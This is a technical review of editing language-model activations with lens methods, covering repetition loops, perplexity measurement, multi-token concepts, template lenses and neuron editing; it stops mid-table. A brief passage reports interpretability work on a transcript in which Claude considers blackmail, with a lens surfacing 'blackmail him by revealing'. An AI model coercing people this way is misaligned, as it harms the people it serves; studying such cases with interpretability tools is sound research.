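Language models can get stuck in loops even when their activations haven't been edited. *Penalty Decoding* (2023) describes a self-reinforcement effect, in which a repetition becomes more likely the more often it has occurred. The effect was strong under greedy decoding and weaker under random sampling. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) links the persistence of loops to specialised neurons whose activation increases with each cycle.

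An edit may start this process sooner. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) divided sentences into five groups by the probability a model initially gave them, then fed each sentence to the model repeatedly. Sentences that started out more probable reached higher probabilities with repetition. A lens edit raises the initial probability of "yoga", so the word should reinforce itself faster once it appears.

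That step is an inference, because these studies did not edit hidden states. A researcher could test it by switching the edit off after the first few repetitions. If the model kept repeating "yoga", the text already written would be enough to sustain the loop, but if it stopped, the edit must have been needed to keep the repetition going.

Models this small would probably produce some repetitive text without any editing. Even the usable SAE example mentions a yoga class in a tree in the jungle of Costa Rica twice. A fair test therefore has to compare edited texts with unedited ones from the same model and decoding method.

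### States that later layers rarely receive

The later layers learned to process the hidden states that ordinary text produces. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that an edited state may not resemble any of these, in which case the layers could respond unpredictably.

The logit lens's reconstruction of Gemma's hidden state differs from the original by about half the original's length, yet output from unedited reconstructions was generally about as coherent as usual. Distance alone therefore does not ruin the text, so the direction of the change must matter too.

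*Steering at the Source* (2026) found that coherence in Qwen2.5-7B collapsed at smaller steering strengths, and more steeply, when the model was steered towards an extreme personality trait than towards neutral behaviour. This fits the idea that extreme traits lead to less familiar states. But steering towards an extreme trait may also change the next word more, so the result does not show that unfamiliar states are the cause.

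Unfamiliar states could help explain failures other than repetition, such as non sequiturs. A constant push towards one word explains repetition more easily than it explains non sequiturs. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting, and the steered texts contained more repetition and more non sequiturs.

The random edits in a strength sweep can help separate these causes. If they damage coherence as much as lens edits of the same length, an unfamiliar state is enough to cause the failure. If the text stays coherent under random edits, the lens edits more likely cause the failure by promoting one word.

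### Words made of several tokens

The tuned lens's "oga" suggests that Llama 2 splits "yoga" into pieces and that the edit promoted only the last one. To write a split word, a model has to output different tokens in turn. An edit that favours the same piece at every step can complete the word once, but then keeps adding that piece. The repeated "Francisco" without "San" looks like the same problem, with words in a name instead of pieces of a word.

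Taimeskhanov and colleagues also observed word fragments with steering vectors. In models whose vocabularies contain shorter pieces, the most likely tokens at high strength included "happ" instead of "happiness". This supports the idea that a strong edit favours single tokens over whole words, but measuring how often splitting causes a lens edit to fail would require comparing split and unsplit words at the same strength.

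### Why lens edits fail at small distances

Bhalla and colleagues report that even the smallest lens edits, measured by edit distance, made the text much less coherent, while coherence declined more gradually with the other methods. Yet among edits that inserted the topic equally often, lens edits kept the text more coherent than most others did.

Both results can be true because a lens edit changes the next word more per unit of distance. A steering vector of the same length may leave the text fluent because it has little effect on the output. When it is long enough to insert "yoga" reliably, it damages the text more than a shorter lens edit with the same success rate.

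The smallest lens edits were also fairly strong. For GPT-2 and Gemma 2, the lowest values of $\alpha$ were not far below $V/d$, which is roughly the value at which a typical word becomes the lens's top prediction. Weaker edits might have shown a more gradual decline.

### Why perplexity misses repetition

Perplexity seems a natural measure of damage, because a language model should find broken text hard to predict. For a text of $n$ tokens it is

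$$\mathrm{PPL} = 2^{-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log_2 p_t},$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the measuring model gives to token $t$ after reading the ones before it. But repetition is easy to predict once it has started.

A normal text of 30 tokens, each with a probability of 1/16, has a perplexity of 16. A failed text might begin with ten strange tokens, each with a probability of 1/64, and then repeat "yoga" 20 times, each with a probability of 95%. Its perplexity is only about 4, so it appears to be the better text by this measure.

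Bhalla and colleagues ran into this problem when they used Llama 3.1 8B to measure the perplexity of edited texts. They set aside the perplexity results, which did not match the coherence scores.

To avoid this problem, the post *A sober look at steering vectors for LLMs* recommends using perplexity to measure how well the *edited* model predicts existing high-quality text. The edit cannot make this text repetitive, so a model that expects "yoga" at every position will do worse.

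Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured how steering changed cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, on a million tokens of web text. Any steering increased it. When steering was weak, the increase was roughly proportional to the square of the strength, so doubling the strength would roughly quadruple the increase. At high strengths, the increase levelled off because the model's output no longer depended on the text.

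This measure cannot detect loops that develop only after several repetitions, because the model predicts each token from a well-written passage rather than from its own output. To find these loops, researchers also have to generate text with the edited model.

### A stronger edit may do something else

Strengthening an edit can change its effect, whereas in the cases so far it produced more of the same effect until the text broke down. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) used gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, to find one steering vector that works for four tasks. At each of four strengths, the vector steers the model towards a different task and none of the others. One of the tasks is to write with negative sentiment.

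In a second experiment, Hewitt found two vectors that each steer the model toward their own task but, when added together, steer it toward an unrelated third task. The results contradict the common assumptions that a longer vector expresses a concept more strongly and that the sum of two vectors expresses both concepts.

Hewitt optimised these vectors to behave this way, so they show that such behaviour is possible, not that it is common. A critic could object that the vectors are unnatural because they do not correspond to anything the model normally represents. Hewitt replies that averages of activations are odd objects too, that vectors found by gradient descent often steer better, and that anyone who relies on the distinction should define "natural" precisely. The reply is fair, but it does not establish how often a lens vector's effect would change with its strength.

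A logit-lens reading of the vector would list the same words at all four strengths, so it could not show the four effects. The differences must arise in the layers that the lens skips. A lens edit that works well at two strengths may therefore fail at a strength between them, and a researcher should read some texts from each strength.

### Checking for repetition

The simplest check is to count repeated sequences of four tokens. In a text that consists of "yoga" 30 times, 26 of the 27 four-token sequences (96%) repeat an earlier one. *Learning to Break the Loop* reports 1.1% for human-written text in its Wikipedia-based test set. Longer texts have more chances to repeat, so the edited and unedited texts should be the same length.

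The texts should also be longer than 30 tokens. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) tested steering over whole conversations with Llama 3.3 70B. A system prompt instructed the model to be dishonest or dismissive, and the edit pushed it back towards honesty or compassion. The paper counted four-word sequences that had appeared in earlier turns and sentences that closely resembled earlier ones.

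In the five-turn honesty conversations, all the steering methods kept the text coherent, but some produced more repetition than others. A high coherence score therefore does not rule out repetition across turns. In the compassion conversations, coherence under uniform steering declined over ten turns, which a test of a single short answer would have missed.

Herbster and colleagues also used the unsteered model to measure how natural the steered text was. This measure has the same weakness as perplexity on generated text, so it cannot replace the repetition counts.

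The mathematical limit provides another way to check whether an edit is too strong. The researcher gives the edited model two unrelated prompts and compares the next-token probabilities. If they are nearly identical, the edit has overridden the prompt and is too strong, even if the first few words of the output look acceptable.

### Editing fewer positions and scaling the edit

Herbster and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a selective edit reduces repetition. They compared a uniform edit, which adds the same vector to every token's state, with two methods that first measure how far each state already points in the wanted direction, $\rho = h\cdot\hat v$. Both leave the state alone if $\rho$ is above a threshold $m$. Below the threshold, one method moves every state to the same target value. The other makes the edit proportional to the shortfall:

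$$h' = h + 2\alpha(m-\rho)\,\hat v .$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this reflects the state across the threshold, so a state just below it barely moves. In both kinds of conversation, the uniform edit caused the most repetition and the proportional edit the least. The two selective methods use the same threshold, so the difference between them suggests that scaling the edit helps in addition to skipping tokens. But their strengths were tuned separately, which could account for part of the difference.

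The threshold does not transfer directly to lens edits, because "yoga" should be the next word at only a few positions, whereas every sentence of an answer can be honest. The lens score for "yoga" would fall below almost any useful threshold nearly everywhere, so the edit would become almost uniform again. Herbster and colleagues saw a similar problem when they steered Llama towards honesty. Ordinary text fell near or below the threshold, and the method with a fixed target lowered the model's scores on general benchmarks.

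An untested alternative is to raise the word to just below the leading word:

$$\delta = \max\Big(0,\; \max_{j\neq i} z_j - g - z_i\Big).$$

Here $\delta$ is the intended rise in the word's score, and $g$ is how far the score remains below the leader's. A pseudoinverse edit would have to divide $\delta$ by $f_{ii}$, the fraction that survives decoding. With a gap of 2, the word gets about 14% of the leader's probability. If the leader's probability is typically 40%, the word has about a 5% chance at each step and roughly an 80% chance of appearing somewhere in 30 tokens. This calculation assumes that the model samples its tokens and that the lens score matches the final score. The second assumption is less accurate in earlier layers.

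Editing only the newest token at each step would not solve the problem, because every generated token would still be edited when it was the newest. Taimeskhanov and colleagues saw a few tokens dominate even when they edited only the last token of the prompt. An edit only there could force the first new word but would leave later positions unedited. Zahedi and colleagues made edits of this kind on Gemma 3, but they measured only the next token, so the effect on the rest of the text remains untested.

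### Stopping the edit or the loop

When an edit promotes a single word, the simplest remedy would be to switch the edit off once the word has appeared. The edit would then stop making the word more likely, and only one mention in the context would remain to encourage repetition. This is untested for lens edits but would be easy to try on the prompts that Bhalla and colleagues used.

An edit still affects the text after it is switched off, because language models store intermediate results for earlier tokens and use them, through attention, when processing later ones. The results stored in layers after the edited one still contain the edit. Running the unedited model again on the text so far would clear them, but the model might then drop the subject after one mention. That is fine for inserting a word but not for keeping a text on a topic.

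Another option is to change the decoding method. Random sampling weakens self-reinforcement in unedited models, and a repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. Neither stops the edit from raising the scores of the tokens it promotes. If a strong lens edit promotes "yoga", penalizing that token might lead the model to produce "Yoga" or "yogi" instead, since their lens vectors are probably similar.

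A researcher could also steer against repetition. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) analyses how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved the mathematics of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that often got stuck in loops. Astra wrote pairs of short texts, one repetitive and one not, and used them to find a direction that isolates looping. It then changed the model's weights, which is equivalent to pushing the activations along that direction by an amount that depends on the current activation. The small model looped without any lens edit, so it is not known whether the same correction would stop a loop that a lens edit keeps causing.

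## Concepts that no single token names

A lens has one vector for each token in the vocabulary. In GPT-2, it has a vector for "coffee" but none for polite refusal, writing in French, or honesty. Many ordinary words also lack a vector because the tokenizer splits them into pieces. Bhalla and colleagues call the logit lens's features "limited and rudimentary" and think this makes it unsuitable for many real applications. To edit a concept without its own vector, a researcher can combine the vectors of several tokens or derive a vector in another way.

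### Ten tokens for one concept

Bhalla and colleagues tried to steer Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B towards religious speech, gendered language and French. They picked these concepts because the SAEs they were testing had matching features, including one for female language and one for Christianity and Islam. For the logit lens, they chose ten tokens for religion, including "Christ", "Allah" and "holy", and ten for gender, including "she", "her" and "herself". They used keyword detectors to check texts for religion and gender, and the language-detection program polyglot to check for French.

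They could not use the logit lens to try to make the model write in French. Raising the score of "French" makes the model write that word, probably in an English sentence. Raising the scores of ten common French words would favour the same ten at every position, but French prose needs a different word at almost every step.

Prompting generally beat the edits on all three concepts, most clearly on French. None of the edits worked reliably across concepts and models, but the logit lens was usually the best at fitting the concept into a sensible answer. In one example, a text about taking photographs outdoors mentioned "God's beautiful creation" and a love of Jesus. Most of the other methods, including SAEs, caused either severe repetition or irrelevant or false statements. One text kept repeating "the last and final prophet", and another described the piano as "actually a Christian Muslim".

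The scoring probably helped the logit lens, because it used a keyword detector and the logit lens promotes religious keywords directly. The detector also missed implicit references, which the concept of religious speech was supposed to include. The religious set mixed words from two religions, so a success shows that the text became religious, but not that a researcher could choose the religion.

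### When a set works better than one word

Adding several lens vectors together can promote what the words have in common. Suppose a set has $n$ tokens whose lens vectors all have length 1, and the cosine between any two of them is $c$. An edit of length 1 along their sum raises the score of each word in the set by

$$a = \sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)c}{n}} .$$

A related word outside the set, with the same cosine $c$ to every member, gains $c/a$.

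| Tokens in the set | Cosine between them | Rise for a word in the set | Rise for a related word outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.13 |

When the ten words' directions have a pairwise cosine of 0.30, the edit raises an unlisted word almost as much as a listed one, because the individual meanings partly cancel and most of the sum points along the shared direction. At a cosine of 0.05, the edit mostly splits its strength among the ten separate words.

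A researcher can check a token set by leaving out a few words that belong to the concept, making the edit, and seeing whether the probabilities of those words rise too. If an edit for "she", "her" and "herself" also raises the probabilities of "daughter" and "actress", it has captured more than the three words.

The pseudoinverse decoder limits this kind of spread because it finds the edit that changes the scores of unlisted tokens least. It avoids changing the score of "daughter" just as it avoids changing the score of "carburettor". The ten-token edits by Bhalla and colleagues used this decoder, so they may have acted more like ten separate token edits than like one edit towards a concept. Adding the plain lens vectors instead would let more of the effect spread to unlisted tokens.

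A researcher should test the combined vector even if each part works alone, because the sum can steer towards something unrelated, as Hewitt's pair of vectors did.

### Words that come in pieces

Inserting a word made of several tokens is sometimes easy. At a moderate strength, a logit-lens edit for "San Francisco" led Gemma 2 to write about the San Francisco Zoo preparing for a disease outbreak, and the text had a coherence score of 8. Once the model has written "San", it can predict "Francisco" without help from the edit.

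A word's first token is much less useful for editing a concept when the model uses the word in its reasoning without writing it. Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to a transcript in which Claude considers blackmail, and the top readings were "black" and "ext", presumably the start of "extortion". For a question that depended on photosynthesis, the best reading was "phot". A vector for "black" also represents the colour and every other word that starts with the same token, so an edit along it is not specific to blackmail.

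Two names may even share their first token. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) compares the direction that steers a model from one software tool to another with the difference between the output vectors of the tools' first tokens. It leaves out pairs whose names begin with the same token, because that difference is then zero.

The Jacobian lens does not extend easily to words made of several tokens, such as "blackmail". To find how a small change in the hidden state affects the word's probability, one must first sample "black" and then measure the effect on "mail". Averaging the lens's scores over the tokens did not help either.

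### The template lens

Gurnee and colleagues therefore built the template lens from examples in which the model was about to produce a particular word. They listed about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages for each. Every passage stopped just before the word would naturally appear and never used it earlier. The passages for a given word varied in topic and style, so that the word was the main thing they shared.

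The team then ran the model on the passages and averaged its hidden states at the final position. If $\mu_w$ is the average for word $w$ at some layer, the template is

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the hidden states over all the passages. The small term $\lambda I$ keeps the inverse stable. Subtracting $\mu$ centres the vector, which removes what the passages for all words share. Multiplying by the inverse covariance whitens it, which shrinks directions in which hidden states vary a lot anyway.

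For example, suppose the states before "blackmail" differ from the overall mean by $(3, 1)$. Across passages, the two coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances of 9 and 1. Ignoring $\lambda$, whitening turns the difference into $(0.33, 1)$. The original differences are each one standard deviation, so they are equally good evidence that "blackmail" comes next. The smaller weight on the first coordinate makes the two count equally, since $0.33 \times 3$ and $1 \times 1$ are both about 1.

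The template is also related to the Jacobian lens through a result called Stein's lemma. Let $g(x)$ be the probability that the model says $w$ next when its hidden state is $x$. If $x$ has a normal distribution, the average gradient of $g$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(x)] = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(x)(x-\mu)\big] = \mathbb{E}[g(x)]\;\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu),$$

where $\mu_w$ is now the average state weighted by the probability of $w$. Under these assumptions, the template points in the direction that raises the probability of the word fastest on average, which is roughly what the Jacobian lens measures for a single token. Hidden states do not have a normal distribution, however, and the model's next word also depends on its states at other positions. The lemma explains why the method might work, but the evidence that it does comes from experiments.

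One test question asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*. Claude answered "Russian". Swapping the Tchaikovsky template for the Beethoven template changed the answer to "German", and the reverse swap worked on a question about Beethoven. Swapping the Jacobian-lens vectors of the names' first tokens, "tch" and "beeth", did not produce these changes.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested questions whose unspoken intermediate concept was one to four tokens long. They used 126 prompts for reading and 112 pairs of concepts for swapping (53 with single-token words and 59 with longer ones). The Jacobian lens became much worse at both tasks as the words got longer, while the template lens did about equally well at every length.

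For single-token words, the two methods performed similarly. The template lens was slightly worse at reading and modestly better at swapping on these prompts, but the order reversed on the earlier set of 50 two-hop questions. These differences are probably not meaningful, since a success rate near 50% on 53 pairs has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The large drop for longer words is more reliable.

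The template lens has several faults:

- In early layers it sometimes skips to the answer, as the tuned lens does. Both methods learn which states come before a word, so they can pick up early clues to the output instead of the concept the model is using.
- At the last layer, the word the model went on to write was among the top ten readings only 67% of the time, counting only words in the lens's list.
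- A few words ranked near the top on many transcripts where they had no apparent relevance. The team removed them from the list, which they acknowledge is not a principled solution.
- Each word needs a few hundred runs of the model, which comes to several million for the full list. A researcher who wants to swap two names needs only a small part of this, though the mean and covariance still require a varied set of passages.

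Whitening may not suit every edit. It produces a good detector, but Sadeghi and Becker found that the best steering directions are usually closer to the plain difference of averages. A researcher who wants to add a word's template to the hidden state could also try $\mu_w - \mu$ without whitening, at the same edit length.

### From words to phrases

The template lens needs a list of words in advance, and there are too many phrases to list. The same team's oracle lens uses one model trained to convert any phrase into a template vector. A second model is trained to propose phrases whose vectors, added together, reconstruct as much of a hidden state as possible. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the phrases accounted for 31% of the whitened variance on average. At the sign-off of an email in the blackmail transcript, one of the proposed phrases was "blackmail him by revealing".

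Gurnee and colleagues present the oracle lens as a way to read hidden states. The model that converts phrases into vectors could also supply directions for edits, but its accuracy for editing would need separate tests. *The logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) describes other variants of the logit lens, some of which output several tokens instead of one.

### Building a steering vector from a few words

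Typing a few words that describe a behaviour and combining their lens vectors would take much less work. Makwana (2026), in *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, tried this with a published Jacobian lens for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. For comparison, Makwana used an existing steering vector for writing in capitals, which other researchers had obtained from a version of the model fine-tuned to answer in capitals.

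The word-based vectors worked very well for simple behaviours, such as writing everything in capitals or speaking oddly. For complex behaviours that were hard to describe clearly in a few words, they were brittle and tended to cause hallucinations. Makwana tested them informally on one small model, chosen partly because it could run on a laptop. The results suggest that the method is worth trying before collecting training data, but they don't show that it would work equally well on larger models.

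Capitals may be an unusually favourable case because vocabularies contain many tokens in capital letters with different meanings. Adding the vectors of several such tokens would cancel much of their meaning and leave a direction for capitals, as in the calculation above. No comparable group of tokens has "being cautious" as its common feature.

*AutoLexSteer* (2026) reports weaker results for a similar shortcut. Its baseline takes the input embedding of a target word, subtracts the average embedding of the words it should replace, and scales the result to length 1. For words made of several tokens, it averages the embeddings of the pieces. The baseline steered the text to some extent, but the output was sometimes incoherent or mixed up meanings. This is a reason for caution about averaging pieces of words, but it does not directly test lens edits, because the baseline uses input embeddings,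 which match the unembedding vectors only in tied models.

Some dispositions do depend partly on a few tokens. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that improve a model's reasoning. The last-layer vector acted as a bias towards opening words such as "To" and "Step". A model that begins its answer with "Step" is likely to continue with "1" and work through the problem in order, so promoting one word at the start can change everything that follows. A lens edit could imitate this vector if it acted only on the first word of the answer. If it acted at every position, it would probably make the model repeat "Step".

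### Languages and styles

Editing a model's representation of the name of a language or style often doesn't change the language or style it writes in. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French" in Claude's activations, Claude named a French author but kept writing in Spanish. They found a related pattern for dialect, register, grammatical number and tone. As with the past tense, each property appeared in the Jacobian lens's readings when the model had to name it, but not when the model only had to predict a fitting next word. A model can therefore write formally without representing the word "formal" in a way that the lens detects, and editing along the vector for "formal" may not change how formally it writes.

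Unembedding vectors from many pairs of words can still provide a direction for a language. Park, Choe and Veitch averaged the differences between the vectors for pairs such as "king" and "roi". The resulting direction favours French words in general over their English counterparts, rather than a few particular words. Adding it to the final hidden state could turn the next word into French while the model's own prediction still determined the meaning. Once the text contained some French words, they would tend to make further French more likely. But Park, Choe and Veitch tested only the next word, so their results do not show that this would produce fluent paragraphs.

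Researchers have usually steered the language of whole texts with vectors built from hidden states. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) used one vector for the topic and another for the language, such as the difference between hidden states on Dutch and English sentences. An edit counted as successful if the output contained the intended word and did not collapse into stuttering. On average, edits succeeded at 20–40% of the layers, and English vectors were the least sensitive to the choice of layer. The best multiplier was 10 for the language vector and 5 for the topic vector, although these multipliers are comparable only if the vectors have similar lengths.

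*ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) averages the hidden states for each language at each layer. To make a model answer in a language different from that of the prompt, it adds

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\frac{r_{\text{target}} - r_{\text{source}}}{\lVert r_{\text{target}} - r_{\text{source}}\rVert},$$

where $r_{\text{target}}$ and $r_{\text{source}}$ are the averages for the two languages. Subtracting the source matters because the prompt itself encourages the model to continue in its own language. The method leaves the first token of the sequence unedited, on the assumption that its state says little about the language. The paper also suggests that keeping the hidden state's original length after the edit may prevent the output from collapsing.

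Activations averaged over whole texts contain information about grammar, word order and function words that no list of tokens covers, and the later layers can still produce the right word at each position. The same approach works for formatting. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) ran prompts with and without an instruction, such as a required output format, and used the difference in activations as a steering vector. The instruction defines the concept, so the researcher doesn't have to find words that represent it.

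Another option is to train a new input token. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) learned tokens for languages, answer lengths and formats. In Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B, the ordinary token closest to the learned token for French was "French", with a cosine of 0.44 to 0.52. The word therefore accounts for only about a fifth to a quarter of the learned vector's squared length. Even this overlap is partly due to initialization, because each learned token started as the average embedding of the words in an instruction. The model also reads these tokens as input, much like a prompt, so their similarity to "French" does not mean that raising the output score of "French" would make the model write in French.

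### When a set of tokens is enough

As a simple rule, a set of tokens can stand for a concept if inserting a few of them by hand into an ordinary answer would make that answer count as a success. Adding "coffee" to a story makes it mention coffee, and replacing "he" with "she" changes a character's gender. But adding "French" to an English sentence doesn't make it French, and adding "honest" to a false statement doesn't make it true.

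The rule has an exception for words that lead the model into the wanted behaviour without further editing, such as "Step" at the start of an answer. To test for this, the researcher can type the opening words into the answer and let the unedited model continue. If the model then shows the wanted behaviour, an edit that promotes those words at the start should also work.

| Target | What to try first |
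|---|---|
| A topic with its own vocabulary, such as religion | the summed lens vectors of about ten closely related tokens |
| A word of several tokens that the model should write | the first token's vector, if few other words begin with it, switched off once the token appears |
| A word of several tokens that the model uses without writing it | template vectors for the old and new words |
| A language | a prompt, or the difference between average states in two languages |
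| A format or writing style | a prompt, or the difference in states with and without an instruction |
| A disposition such as honesty | a prompt, or a steering vector from contrasting answers |

To test whether the tokens are enough, a researcher can compare the token-based vector with a steering vector built from examples. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* compares four directions of the same length: the fitted steering direction, the output vector of the target's first token, the difference between the target's and the source's vectors, and a random direction. If the token vector works as well as the fitted one, the examples add little. If it works only as well as the random one, the token's score isn't a useful means of controlling the concept. The judge should assess the concept without searching for the tokens in the set, since any edit that inserts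 them would otherwise pass.

A concept may still be steerable when a token set fails to steer it. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) found that some concepts that seemed impossible to steer became completely steerable after subtle changes in how they extracted the vector. One choice they examined was which tokens' hidden states to use. A lens vector doesn't involve this choice because it comes from the model's weights.

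## Using a lens to choose what to edit in weights, layers and image models

A researcher can also use a lens only to decide what to change, and then make the change with another method. The edit can follow a direction taken from the model's weights, for example, or from its hidden states for a particular word. A misleading readout still leads the researcher to edit the wrong target.

### Feed-forward vectors as lists of words

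The feed-forward part of a layer, the MLP, builds its update from thousands of neurons. Each neuron compares the hidden state with a stored vector $k_i$ and adds a multiple of a second stored vector $v_i$:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(k_i \cdot h).$$

The output vector $v_i$ is the same for every text, and only the coefficient $m_i$ varies. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) read the output vectors with the logit lens, as one can read a steering vector. One vector in GPT-2 gave "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", and another gave "which", "whose" and "whom".

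Graduate students then looked for patterns of at least four tokens in the top 30 tokens of each of 120 GPT-2 vectors. They could assign 37% of the tokens to a concept, compared with 16% for random vectors of similar size, so people find some patterns even in meaningless lists. The combined output of a whole layer was harder to read than a single vector. The students could assign only 11.8% of its top tokens to a concept, not counting function words and punctuation.

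Geva and colleagues used these lists to make GPT-2 less toxic. They had found that a word usually ranks first because a few vectors promote it strongly, and rarely because other vectors suppress its competitors. They therefore strengthened vectors that promote harmless words instead of weakening vectors that promote insults. They picked ten vectors, set each coefficient to 3, and had the model write 20 tokens after each of 1,225 prompts that tend to bring out toxic text. They used Perspective API, an automatic grader, to identify toxic continuations.

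| Method | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 58.5% | 21.7 |
| Ten vectors picked by hand | 30.8% | 25.3 |
| Ten vectors picked by automatic grading of their top tokens | 52.7% | 23.8 |
| Self-Debiasing | 37.2% | 23.9 |
| Banning a list of words | 46.9% | not reported |

Self-Debiasing uses an extra prompt to find which words would be more likely in a toxic text, then lowers their probabilities. The hand-picked vectors reduced toxicity more than Self-Debiasing did, but they also raised perplexity more.

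Both sets of ten vectors came from logit-lens readouts, so the lens alone does not explain the success of the first set. The automatic grader screened for lists without toxic words. A list of units such as "kg" and "yards" would pass, but promoting units does little to displace an insult. The people looked for coherent groups of positive words such as "safe" and "thank", and found them in under five minutes. The lens let them search tens of thousands of vectors without any training or labelled examples, but they used their judgement to choose among them.

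Fixing the coefficients at 3 adds $\sum_i (3 - m_i)v_i$ to the layer's output. When the original coefficients $m_i$ are small, this is nearly the same vector at every position, so the edit risks making the text repetitive, as adding any constant vector does. Twenty tokens are too few to show much repetition. Strengthening ten random vectors by the same amount would show how much of the fall in toxicity came from disturbing the model.

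### Reading neurons with the Jacobian lens

Many researchers gave up on interpreting individual neurons because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of text. Shone and Dunlap returned to them in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), written as part of Anthropic's Fellows Program. They used the Jacobian lens to read what each neuron adds to the hidden state, because this lens accounts for how later layers respond. They then tested their readings by switching neurons off or moving a neuron's output to another layer.

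One neuron in layer 28 of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B pushes the model's output towards "John" on topics as different as John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the texts that activate this neuron did not mention the name, so a researcher searching such descriptions for "John" would have missed the neuron.

This neuron also shows how a readout can mislead. In newer models, a gate multiplies each neuron's activation, and the result can be strongly negative. The "John" neuron contributes only when its activation is negative, so it adds the reverse of its stored vector. The top tokens of the stored vector are therefore the ones the neuron suppresses, and strengthening the vector makes "John" less likely. This problem hardly arises in GPT-2, whose activation function never goes far below zero.

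Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, and that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. But they usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a lens can help find them. Switching off only the neuron with the clearest readout, however, is unlikely to make the model lose the fact.

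*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) covers practical uses. The selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. As detectors of harmful text, they generally beat keyword and similarity search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The steering result is better than Geva and colleagues' because it includes a comparison with trained methods. It is weaker evidence for the lens, because the selection combined Jacobian-lens readouts with automated descriptions and the passages that activated each neuron most. Repeating the selection without the readouts would measure what they contribute.

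Other researchers select or describe neurons without any vocabulary readout. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to estimate how much each neuron affects a chosen output. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject. A lens would work poorly for finding these neurons, because neurons that track whether a subject is plural don't have to promote any particular word.

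*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) traced what drives each neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and which later neurons use its output. AI agents then ran experiments and wrote a description of each neuron. Using only a description, a judge model distinguished passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test checks whether the description captures what activates the neuron, but the result of an edit depends on what the neuron's output does.

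Tigges and colleagues also found that the model's loss rose by only 2.9% when they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step. This suggests that an editor can ignore most neurons for any given token. However, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons. The largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest did (21.5% against 37.9%), but about twenty times as many in total. Steering does not require control of every neuron that matters, but ten hand-picked vectors may well do less in a large model than they did in GPT-2.

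The readout is a sensible place to start for an editor who wants to promote a word or topic, since it needs no examples of the behaviour. If the editor has examples and wants to change how the model handles them, gradients measure the relevant effect more directly. Better lenses may change this comparison. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe the J++ lens, which gives less weight to text positions with noisy gradients and filters out spurious tokens. It showed intermediate concepts more reliably than the original Jacobian lens, and researchers can use it on neurons in the same way because it is still a single matrix per layer.

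### Subtracting an early layer from the last

DoLa (Chuang et al., 2024) uses the logit lens to make a model's answers more factual. It changes only the output probabilities, not the hidden states. The method assumes that factual knowledge enters mainly in the later layers, so a word whose probability rises sharply between an early layer and the last should be more trustworthy than one that was likely all along.

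At each step, DoLa applies the logit lens to a set of candidate layers and picks the one whose probabilities differ most from the final ones. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint. If $q_P$ is the distribution at the chosen early layer and $q_L$ the final one, the new probabilities are

$$\hat p(v) \propto \frac{q_L(v)}{q_P(v)} \quad \text{if } q_L(v) \ge \tau \max_w q_L(w),$$

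and zero for all other tokens. The cutoff $\tau$, often 0.1, keeps the division from promoting words that were never plausible.

Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia gives "Sydney" 40% and "Canberra" 35%, with no other word above the cutoff. If the early layer gave "Sydney" 10% and "Canberra" 1%, dividing the final probabilities by the early ones gives ratios of 4 and 35, so "Canberra" gets 90% after the contrast. If the early layer gave both words 0.1%, the ratios are 400 and 350, and the contrast leaves the words' relative probabilities unchanged.

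Chuang and colleagues reported DoLa results only for the first Llama family. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested DoLa on ten models from seven families. The table gives two of their scores. The TruthfulQA score is the share of questions for which the model prefers the one true answer to popular falsehoods, and the FACTOR score is the share of news passages for which it prefers the true continuation.

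| Model | TruthfulQA: plain → DoLa | FACTOR: plain → DoLa |
|---|---|---|
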